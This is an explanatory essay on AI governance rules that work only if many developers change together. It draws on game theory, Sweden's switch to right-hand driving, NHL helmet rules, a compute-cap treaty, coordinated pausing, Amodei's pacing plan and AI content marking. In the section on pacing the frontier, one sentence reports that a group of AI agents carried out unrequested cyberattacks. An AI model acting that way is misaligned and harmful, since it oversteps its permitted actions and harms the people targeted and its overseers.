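# AI Rules That Work Only If Many Developers Change Together

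## What is a rule that depends on a one-time success among many developers?

AI governance covers the laws, standards and agreements that steer how companies and states build artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train the most capable AI models of the day, or ones close to them. Proposals for governing these developers often center on a constraint, meaning a limit or duty that developers accept, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model or a test that a model must pass before release.

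A cap on training achieves little until most developers have accepted it, because a company that adopts one alone slows itself down while its rivals go on to train larger models. Other rules are useful even if only one company adopts them. If a company guards its models better against theft, for example, they become harder to steal whatever its rivals do, and each company that follows adds some protection of its own. Some people who propose caps also claim that once all the developers have changed, none of them will want to change back. On that view, the only difficulty is getting them all to change once.

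A change of this sort can be called a "joint transition", which is a descriptive label and not an established term in economics or law. It has three defining features. First, the constraint achieves little below a participation threshold, the number or share of parties that must take part for it to serve its purpose. Second, the parties have to move at about the same time, since anyone who moves early takes on the burden without the benefit. Third, the proposers expect the result to maintain itself afterwards, though they can be wrong.

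### What the threshold counts

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), by the economist Thomas Schelling, studies either-or choices in which each person's decision affects everyone else. His examples show that a threshold can depend on how many people take part or on how many don't. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need enough contributors to keep each share of the cost small, however many others use the light for free. An agreement to save the whales fails if too many whalers stay outside it, because they will ruin the catch however many others hold back.

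In a third example, a hundred owners have one vessel each, and the harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels are out at once. Some owners agree to sail only a third of the time. If 90 owners join the scheme, 30 of their vessels and the 10 unrestrained ones are out at once, which makes exactly 40. If only 89 join, the harbour clogs, so the scheme works with at most ten free riders. A cap on AI training looks more like the whales or the harbour than the lighthouse, because one or two developers outside it, if they are capable enough, could undo what the rest achieve.

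### Two games that look alike

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Whether a joint transition can sustain itself depends on whether "everyone keeps the rule" is an equilibrium. It is an equilibrium in one standard game from game theory but not in another.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by breaking the rule whatever the others do, but all lose if all break it. For example, two developers, A and B, might face a cap on training. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and the numbers are only illustrative.

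| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks the cap | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by breaking the cap whether B keeps it (4 instead of 3) or breaks it (1 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so both break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. A promise to keep the cap does not help, because when the time comes to keep it, each still prefers to break it.

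A coordination game has at least two equilibria, and each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The table becomes a coordination game if a developer that breaks the cap alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because breaking it drives customers away.

| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A breaks the cap | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

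Now A prefers to keep the cap if B keeps it (3 against 2) and to break it if B breaks it (1 against 0). Both "everyone keeps it" and "everyone breaks it" are equilibria. The developers may keep breaking the cap for years, each waiting for the other to change, but once both keep it, neither has a reason to break it.

The distinction matters for policy because a coordination game may need solving only once, while a prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement for as long as the rule is to last. A penalty of 2 on any developer that breaks the cap while the other keeps it would turn the first table into the second, but somebody would have to be ready to impose that penalty every year. Schelling similarly distinguishes improvements that are "self-enforcing once arrived at" from those that require coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision, or some way of making each party's choice conditional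 on everybody else's.

The distinction is less clear with more than two parties. Suppose there are ten developers. One that stays out of a rule gets 2 points for every developer that adopts it. One that adopts gets 5 points for every other adopter but loses a fixed 14 points. A lone adopter therefore loses 14. With four adopters, each gets 1 point (15 from the three others, less 14), slightly more than the zero they would get if nobody adopted, but any of them could quit and get 6. With six adopters, each gets 11 and would get only 10 by quitting, and the remaining four do better by joining. The rule therefore has two thresholds. Four adopters are enough for the group to gain from its own restraint, and six are enough for the restraint to hold without enforcement and spread. With four or five, the agreement benefits its members, but each would gain more by leaving.

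If the industry has only five developers and the payoffs stay the same, each developer gets 6 when all five adopt, but one that quits gets 8. The coordination game has become a prisoner's dilemma because there are too few developers to reach the higher threshold. Schelling calls the multi-person prisoner's dilemma a "truncated dual equilibrium". He adds that this holds only where the benefit depends on the number of adopters and not on their share.

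### Sweden changes sides, 1967

Sweden drove on the left until the early morning of Sunday, 3 September 1967. Its neighbours drove on the right, and more than nine in ten Swedish drivers already had cars built for right-hand traffic. Baldwin's *Sweden changes to right-hand driving* cites a study which found that accidents involving Swedish vehicles abroad and foreign vehicles in Sweden were both rising faster than the number of border crossings. The presumed cause was the difference in driving rules. In a non-binding referendum in 1955, about 83 per cent of voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963 and gave the country four years to prepare.

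A state commission ran the preparations, including a long programme of public education. Workers put up a second set of traffic signals at the junctions and wrapped them in black plastic. They also painted new lines on the roads, hid them under tape, and had to remove or replace about 350,000 signs. POLIS's *Changing direction overnight* (2020) puts the cost at more than 2.6 billion kronor in today's money. According to Baldwin, the government paid most of it.

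On the night of the change, the authorities banned non-essential traffic from one o'clock until six. According to The Local, the cars still on the road stopped at 4.45, crossed slowly to the other side, stopped again and waited. At five the radio announced that Sweden now drove on the right. A traffic engineer who worked on the change in Malmö later told BBC Worklife, in *A ‘Thrilling’ Mission to Get the Swedish to Change Overnight*, that "we really didn’t know how it would work out". It worked out well, with 157 reported accidents that day, all of them minor according to reports at the time. The following Monday had fewer accidents than any recent Monday because drivers were being unusually careful. By 1969 the accident rate had returned to its earlier level, but drivers still kept to the right.

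A driver who returned to the left on 4 September would have met oncoming traffic head-on. This was equally true for people who had voted against the change. An equilibrium can hold without anyone's approval. A driver could think the change was a mistake and want all of Sweden to switch back, but still not want to switch back alone.

Sweden's switch to driving on the right is the simplest case of a joint transition. One parliament had authority over every driver, anyone could see which side a car was on, and a driver who broke the new rule risked an immediate crash, with no court needed to impose a penalty. A developer that secretly exceeds a training cap faces no such immediate consequence.

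### Hockey helmets

Schelling opens his paper with a case in which social pressure kept an old habit in place. In 1969 Teddy Green, of the Boston Bruins, suffered a serious head injury from a hockey stick. Newsweek asked why professional players did not wear helmets. One star blamed vanity. Others thought a helmet would make them play worse, or feared ridicule from opponents. An unnamed player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't." He thought nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that Boston television viewers could see he didn't.

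So without a universal rule, players who would have welcomed one did not wear helmets. It is less certain how many such players there were. According to a 2005 Taipei Times column retelling the story, players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. Schelling's paper mentions no such ballot, and its evidence is the handful of remarks in Newsweek.

Those remarks also describe two different strategic problems. If players avoid helmets for fear of ridicule, they have a coordination problem, and a rule helps by changing how people see a player who wears one. Schelling notes that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. But if a player believes he sees and hears better bareheaded, he has a reason to take his helmet off even when everyone else wears one, and he will keep it on only if a referee enforces the rule.

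The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979. According to the hockey writer Sal Barry (2019), the rule bound players who entered the league after 1 June of that year, while anyone who had signed his first professional contract earlier could opt out by signing a waiver. By then only about 30 per cent of players were still bareheaded. Most of the change had therefore happened before the rule, which fits badly with the idea that a group stays trapped until somebody organises a switch. Schelling offers a way to understand this later in his paper. If people differ in how many others must move before they will, the least reluctant go first, their example brings in the next, and the change can spread widely without a common date. A joint transition is necessary only if too few people have moved to persuade the next to follow.

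The exemption let the remaining players go without helmets until they retired. By Barry's count, no more than about ten of them were left ten years later, and the last, Craig MacTavish, played until 1997. Several gave practical reasons. Harold Snepsts tried different helmets and could not hear well in them, and Guy Lafleur said he had started to play well when he stopped wearing his. These men stayed bareheaded when nearly everyone around them wore a helmet, so they, at least, were not waiting for others to change.

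Exempting existing players probably made the rule easier to pass, and it did little harm, since a helmet protects its wearer just as well when other players go without. A similar exemption would make a cap on AI training ineffective, because existing developers are the ones the cap has to bind.

From 1992 to 1994 the league made helmets optional again. According to The Hockey News, it hoped that recognisable faces would help sell the sport on television. Apart from the handful of veterans who were already exempt, only one player went without a helmet in regular play, for three games according to a newspaper at the time, or ten as he remembered it. The star Brett Hull went bareheaded in an all-star exhibition but said he would not do it in an ordinary game because it was too dangerous. It seems that by then players wore helmets out of habit and no longer needed the rule.

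It did not carry over to visors, the next piece of equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Easy on the Eyes* reported in 2003 that only 32 per cent of players wore them, and players again spoke of ridicule and manliness. When the NHL did require visors, from the 2013–14 season, it again exempted veterans by applying the rule only to players with fewer than 25 games of experience.

### Agreement, compliance and duration

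People who call a joint transition a success may mean that enough parties agreed to it, that the parties then did what they had agreed, or that they were still doing it years later. A transition can succeed in one of these senses but not another.

The other two can be present without agreement. Swedish drivers never agreed to switch sides of the road, but parliament decided for them and they all switched on the same morning. Frontier developers work under several governments with no common parliament, so they would have to reach agreement by bargaining.

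Compliance depends a good deal on what others can see. Schelling points out that some choices are visible to everyone, some can be revealed or concealed, and a few, such as polluting a public pond, may be impossible to reveal even afterwards. Everyone in an arena can see whether a hockey player is wearing a helmet. A training run inside a company's own data centre is much less visible, so the other parties would need some way to verify that each is keeping the rule.

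A cap that holds now may not last, because payoffs can change. In the second table above, the cap holds because a developer that breaks it alone gets 2, while one that keeps it gets 3. If better technology or a richer market raises that 2 above 3, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the agreement is unchanged and they have all complied so far.

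## Which proposals for governing AI need developers to change together?

Four proposals wholly or partly require developers to change together: a treaty that caps training, a scheme for pausing after a failed safety test, a plan to slow down the leading companies, and a duty to mark AI-generated content. Some of them combine steps that one developer could take alone with others that have little value until nearly everyone takes part.

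### A treaty to halt training

A real cap on training needs details that a table of payoffs leaves out, such as a limit on the size of training runs and a way to detect secret ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) address both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. They think the halt might last for decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

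The parties to this agreement are states. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible over time.

The cap is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Scher and colleagues give two example thresholds. Nobody could start a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than frontier developers already use. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and its inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission.

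To check this, the coalition would track chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, and only a few companies can make them. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

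Under the limit of 16, developers could use a small unmonitored group of chips to evade the approval rule, but evading the ban this way would be very slow. An H100 can perform around 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, and perhaps half that in practice. By rough arithmetic, 16 of them would reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

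A limit on computing power would not be enough by itself, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. The agreement would therefore also restrict research that advances frontier AI or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for safe and narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, few enough for governments to interview them. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. These checks seem weaker than the ones on chips, because an idea uses no electricity that inspectors could detect and its discoverer may keep it secret.

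One capable holdout is enough to defeat the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, deny chips to non-members, and use sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, its members could take stronger measures to disrupt a project.

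Whether such a treaty could sustain itself depends on what governments believe. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill its own citizens has nothing to gain by building it first, so it would keep the cap as long as the others did. A government that thinks the danger is small and the reward is large faces a prisoner's dilemma. Scher and colleagues expect more countries to join as they come to understand the risks, but their proposal includes sanctions in case some are not persuaded.

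They acknowledge that "there is not yet political will for such an agreement". They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though advances in AI would weaken it. They offer it as an end goal that countries could approach in stages.

### Pausing after a failed test

The treaty would stop all developers at once and keep them stopped. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had proposed a narrower, five-step arrangement in 2023, in which developers stop only when a test result justifies it.

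1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find software vulnerabilities or to help develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards.
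5. Developers resume work only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

During a pause, developers would stop training and releasing the models concerned, restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and stop publishing related research. They cannot restrict access to an open-source model, because anyone may have downloaded a copy. Alaga and Schuett conclude that participants should not make frontier models open-source.

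These proposals leave open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, and how similar another developer's model must be before that developer has to stop too. A company that would rather continue could argue that its rival's failed test was not serious enough, or that its own model is too different for the result to apply.

A developer could also avoid taking part by never running the tests. Alaga and Schuett expect some to do this, because testing takes time and companies want to release their models quickly. A developer that doesn't look for dangerous capabilities will rarely find a reason to pause. If it also ignores other developers' pauses, it can sell the kind of models they are holding back.

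The four versions of the scheme differ in who would enforce a pause. In the first, pausing is voluntary and the only sanction is public pressure. In the second, developers agree to pause under stated conditions, and could hold one another liable for breaking the agreement if it were legally binding. In the third, one auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pauses.

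Public pressure or a contract could hold developers to a pause if any developer that carried on alone would lose enough by doing so. An auditor makes it harder to skip the tests unnoticed, but only for the developers that have hired it. A law could bind even unwilling developers, but only within its government's jurisdiction. Alaga and Schuett say that without some monitoring, the scheme relies on goodwill.

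In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent of 51 respondents agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the question did not cover what a company should do if its rivals carried on. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Such a clause allows one company that rejects the requirements to weaken them for companies that had accepted them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the European Commission's AI Office has discussed these clauses with developers and told them that they could invoke one only in exceptional circumstances.

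Antitrust law may prevent even willing developers from agreeing, because it restricts agreements between competitors and could cover a joint decision to delay products. Alaga and Schuett call this one of the main obstacles to their scheme and suggest that a third party, such as an auditor, could reduce the problem by passing on the news of a failed test. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together on safety would attract regulators' scrutiny. Felstead (2026) considers the same obstacle to a coordinated pause in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

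### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, asked for a way around that obstacle in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he does not want training to stop. Two developments persuaded him: AI systems are doing more of the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

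His plan has three steps, each needing more parties than the one before. The first is to let outside evaluators work inside each company. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have a desk, a badge, a company laptop and access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. They could talk to employees and publish their conclusions. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not suppress a finding for being unfavourable. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. He gives METR as an example of a suitable organisation. Alaga and Schuett had suggested it as a possible auditor under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

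One company can take this step alone, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) judges the promise credible because it costs money, puts confidentiality at risk and limits managers' freedom. Infobae rightly objects that being watched is not the same as slowing down, but Amodei intends this step to make later promises verifiable. A company would have more reason to believe that its rival was keeping to a limit if METR had people in the rival's offices.

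The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. These could include capability thresholds and budgets for computing power, according to Il Foglio. The companies would need the government's help. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei requested an antitrust waiver, which the heads of three rival developers endorsed in some form within hours. Amodei would prefer regulation, which would also cover companies that are unwilling to cooperate, as he notes in a passage reproduced in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. But laws take time to pass, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

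The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. He thinks such a limit is barely possible.

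The column in The New Indian Express argues that the comparison fails because satellites can count missiles, but nobody can measure an AI's self-improvement from outside. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside might be able to tell the difference, but China would have to let them in.

A developer that refuses to take part does little harm to the first step, because METR can report on Anthropic even if other companies don't let it in. A refusal could do much more harm to a shared limit, which Amodei presents as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

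A company can still slow down a little by itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and describes what Anthropic is doing voluntarily. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it to improve future ones, Amodei promises in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). So he would accept a wait at least four times as long if his competitors had to observe it too. Fear of losing ground may not fully explain the difference, since he calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step.

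Critics suspect that leading companies also want to protect themselves from competition. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's rules would favour established companies such as Anthropic, because newcomers would struggle to afford them. Il Foglio notes that if three fierce competitors in any other industry agreed to regulate how fast their products improve, people would call it a cartel. Such an agreement could both slow a dangerous race and protect the leading companies, so a waiver would have to specify what companies may agree on.

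### Marking what AI systems make

A rule that all AI-generated content must carry a mark does not require anyone to slow down. The mark may be metadata, which is information stored with a file, or a watermark, which is a pattern in the content itself that software can detect. If a picture carries a reliable mark, a viewer can learn that AI made it, even if only one company marks its pictures. It is harder to ensure that people can trust a picture that has no mark.

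A missing AI mark is weak evidence that a picture is a photograph until almost every generator marks its output. Suppose 1,000 pictures are circulating, half of them photographs and half AI-generated. If half of the AI pictures carry a mark, 250 of the 750 unmarked pictures, or one in three, came from AI. If 90 per cent carry a mark, 50 of the 550 unmarked pictures came from AI, or one in eleven. At 99 per cent, it is 5 of 505, or about one in a hundred.

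Even these figures are too optimistic for the pictures that matter most, because people who want to deceive will look for a generator that leaves no mark. One good unmarked generator could serve all of them. It would also become more useful to them as other developers joined the scheme, since the public would more readily believe an unmarked picture. This differs from driving on the right, where the last driver on the left has more reason to switch once almost everyone else has.

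Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems put on the market from that date, and since 2 December to older ones. A separate duty requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial.

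The European Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in June on how to comply with the law. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that companies that do not sign must show in other ways that they comply, and may face greater scrutiny. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* (2026), the code's drafters concluded that no single marking technique is good enough, so signatories must use at least two layers of marking where necessary. Signatories are also expected to offer tools that let users, researchers and authorities check whether content came from AI.

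Text is harder to mark. The National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* explains that the code accepts a single layer of marking for free-form text that cannot carry metadata. Uuk reports that in August Anthropic set out how it would mark the text that its model Claude produces.

It would matter less that some developers don't mark AI-generated content if experts could recognise it without a mark. But the code makes such forensic detection optional because it is not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements, as The National Law Review also reports. A legal duty on providers also does not stop a person from running a downloaded model at home with the marking removed.

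Another norm is that developers should preserve people's ability to oversee a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to Rodriguez, reading this reasoning is one of the best ways to know what an AI is doing.

### How the four compare

All four proposals require continued action, even where the parties agree only once. Amodei's plan has two rows because its first step works without the others.

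| Proposal | Participation threshold | Effect of one hold-out | Once or repeatedly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty to halt training (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China at first, then every country that could train large models | A capable one defeats the halt when it catches up | Continuously, perhaps for decades |
| Coordinated pausing (Alaga and Schuett) | Ideally all frontier developers | It can release what the others are holding back | Each time a model fails its tests |
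| Embedded evaluators (Amodei, step 1) | One company | Little, since evaluators can still work elsewhere | Continuously |
| Limits on the pace of progress (Amodei, steps 2 and 3) | Frontier companies in democratic countries, then authoritarian governments too | It gains ground while the others slow down | For as long as the limits apply |
| Universal marking | Almost every generator that can produce convincing content | Deceivers can use it, so a missing mark proves little | With every output, though software can do it automatically |

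## Why might developers who all prefer the new rule still not adopt it?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange to mean that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

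Two developers can want the same outcome and still fail to reach it, because each has to act before it knows what the other will do. Economists call doubt about what others will do "strategic uncertainty", to distinguish it from doubt about the facts, such as how dangerous a technology is.

### A race that can settle in two ways

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a game in which two companies race to develop a technology over several rounds, nine on average. In each round, a company chooses Safe, which moves it one step forward, or Unsafe, which moves it one and a half. Safe also earns 1 point against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while Unsafe earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and the two split the prize if they tie. But a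 winner that has chosen Unsafe may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of a setback rises with the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, up to a fixed maximum.

Suppose each company must choose one policy for the whole race and the maximum risk is 70 per cent. Two safe companies tie, so each gets 59 points, 50 for the prize and 9 for the rounds. A safe company with an unsafe rival loses the race and gets only its round payments of 5.4 points. The rival earns 121.6 points but has only a 30 per cent chance of keeping them, for an average of 36.5. Two unsafe companies earn 68 points each, with the same chance of keeping them, for an average of 20.4.

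| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A is safe | 59, 59 | 5.4, 36.5 |
| A is unsafe | 36.5, 5.4 | 20.4, 20.4 |

This is a coordination game. Company A does better by matching company B, whether B is safe (59 against 36.5) or unsafe (20.4 against 5.4). It is therefore an equilibrium for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe, although both companies prefer the safe outcome.

A's best choice therefore depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to B being safe. Being safe gives A an average of 59*q* + 5.4(1 − *q*), and being unsafe gives 36.5*q* + 20.4(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is about 0.40, so A does better by being safe only if it thinks B is more than about 40 per cent likely to be safe.

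A somewhat smaller danger makes this much harder. At a maximum risk of 55 per cent, an unsafe company averages 54.7 against a safe rival and 30.6 against an unsafe one. Both companies still prefer being safe together, which averages 59, to being unsafe together. But A now needs to be about 85 per cent sure that B will keep the rule. If A were only 80 per cent sure, it would do better to break the rule.

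Whatever its rival does, a developer does better by being unsafe if the risk is below about 51.5 per cent, and by being safe if it is above about 92 per cent. Both outcomes are equilibria only between those figures.

They are equilibria only because each company must commit to one policy for the whole race. If companies can change policy between rounds, one can be unsafe once and safe afterwards. Against a rival that is always safe, it finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with a setback risk of only about 8 per cent in a nine-round race. When Fernández Domingos and Han allow strategies that respond to the rival, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the risk levels they examine. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both companies to start safe and then copy each other's last move, which requires each to see what the other did.

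### How people played it

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to play the game in pairs. The main analysis covers 338 of the 340 who completed it. Each participant took the role of a company and could see the other player's past choices, progress and accumulated risk. The prize of 100 points was worth £2. The maximum risk was 10 per cent for some pairs, 60 per cent for others and 90 per cent for the rest.

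The researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan that people would play more safely at a risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but the results did not show this. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time at a risk of 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent at 60 and 56.4 per cent at 90. By the arithmetic above, raising the risk from 60 to 90 per cent lowers the trust needed to justify the safe choice from about 68 per cent to 3 per cent. Participants evidently did not reason that way. Their appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict how they played either.

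The best predictor of a participant choosing Unsafe in the main analysis was the rival's previous choice. The odds were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after it chose Safe, controlling for the participant's own last choice and position in the race. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. Participants who were ahead chose Unsafe less often after rounds in which both had chosen Safe, but this result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

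Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. They also warn that the patterns do not show cause and effect, since a rival's last move is partly a response to earlier ones. They added the group facing a 10 per cent risk later, and its make-up was different: 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent risk group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent risk group, although the statistical analysis adjusts for nationality. The players were anonymous strangers competing for small sums, whereas the people who run AI companies know one another. A setback in the game also hurts only the company that suffers it, while a disaster caused by advanced AI could hurt everyone.

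### Doubt about what the other company wants

So far both companies have known each other's payoffs, but in practice a company may be unsure whether its rival wants the rule at all. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) showed that this uncertainty alone can keep an industry where it is. Farrell and Saloner studied firms that benefit from using the same technical standard. They found that such firms can get stuck with an inferior standard when their information is incomplete, but not when they have the same preferences and know everything relevant about one another. They call this problem "excess inertia".

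Full information removes the trap because a firm can go first, knowing the others will follow. Suppose that in the example with a 70 per cent risk, A can visibly and permanently switch to Safe before B decides. B then gets 59 by following and 36.5 by staying unsafe, so it follows. A can predict this, so it switches. With more firms, the same reasoning starts with the last one. It will switch if all the others have, so the firm before it can safely switch too, and so on back to the first.

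Now suppose A suspects that B puts the maximum risk at only 40 per cent. If B believes that, it expects about 73 points from being unsafe against a safe rival and won't follow. A would then get 5.4 points instead of the 20.4 it gets when both are unsafe. Going first is worthwhile for A only if it thinks B is at least 28 per cent likely to follow, or 47 per cent if A puts the risk at 55 per cent. These thresholds are lower than the 40 and 85 per cent that A needed when the two companies chose at the same time, because A's move now influences B's. But if each company rates the other's willingness below the threshold, neither will start, even if both would have followed. Each also has a reason to wait in the hope that the other will take the risk first.

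Developers can ask each other whether they want the change, but they can't always trust the answers. Farrell and Saloner consider how far communication can overcome the problem. Two companies that both want the change have no reason to hide it, but a company that privately thinks the danger is small has a reason to claim it is large. In the example, a company that puts the risk at 40 per cent expects 73 points if its rival is safe and only 41 if its rival is unsafe, so it gains by talking its rival into restraint. When a chief executive says he would pause if everyone else did, his rivals therefore cannot tell from the statement alone whether he is sincere.

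Going first is harder when the change takes time. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner found that if an industry can move to a new standard only gradually, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else, which can itself keep the industry on the old standard. They also found that an industry may switch too readily, because adopting a new standard strands the people still using the old one.

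### Knowing that the others know

Companies may fail to coordinate even when they know each other's preferences. Suppose A and B both put the risk at 70 per cent, both want to be safe together, and each has privately learned this about the other. A may still not know whether B has learned what A prefers. If A thinks B considers A reckless, A should expect B to be unsafe in self-defence, and then A's best choice is to be unsafe too. B may reason the same way about A.

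They lack common knowledge of each other's preferences. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor will be late. Each student may know this but think that nobody else does. Once one of them says it aloud in front of the rest, they all know that they all know. A joint public statement by two chief executives could likewise make their preferences common knowledge.

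Developers could all know that they prefer the new rule and still not know what the others will do. In the 70 per cent example, if the companies choose at the same time, both being unsafe remains an equilibrium even when the whole payoff table is common knowledge. David Hume, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as perhaps the first to write explicitly about mutual knowledge in coordination, held in 1740 that people must know what behaviour to expect from one another. AI companies that share a wish to pause would also need a shared expectation that everyone will pause, for instance on a particular date.

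Common knowledge in the strict sense may be impossible to reach. In a standard puzzle, two generals will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. If one sends a plan, he doesn't know that it has arrived until he gets a reply. The other then doesn't know whether the reply has arrived, and further messages never remove all doubt. Simple mathematical models predict that the generals will never attack, however reliable the messengers are. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) argues that attacking would sometimes be rational, and that the models go wrong by assuming that the generals have common knowledge of each other's rationality. The two-developer example also suggests that companies don't need certainty, since at a 70 per cent risk, 40 per cent confidence is enough.

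### Seeing the other company stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine how much it matters whether a company can see what its rival does and trust it to be rational. In their model, two companies each advance their technology until they decide to stop, and a company that stops cannot start again. The further the leader goes, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

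If each company can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race ends at the point where a company would lose more from the added danger than it would gain from a longer lead, even if its rival had already stopped. A company that stops there can therefore count on its rival to stop too. The logic resembles Farrell and Saloner's.

That chain breaks if a company takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, because the rival falls behind for so long that stopping isn't worthwhile. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is certain if the companies follow it.

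Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

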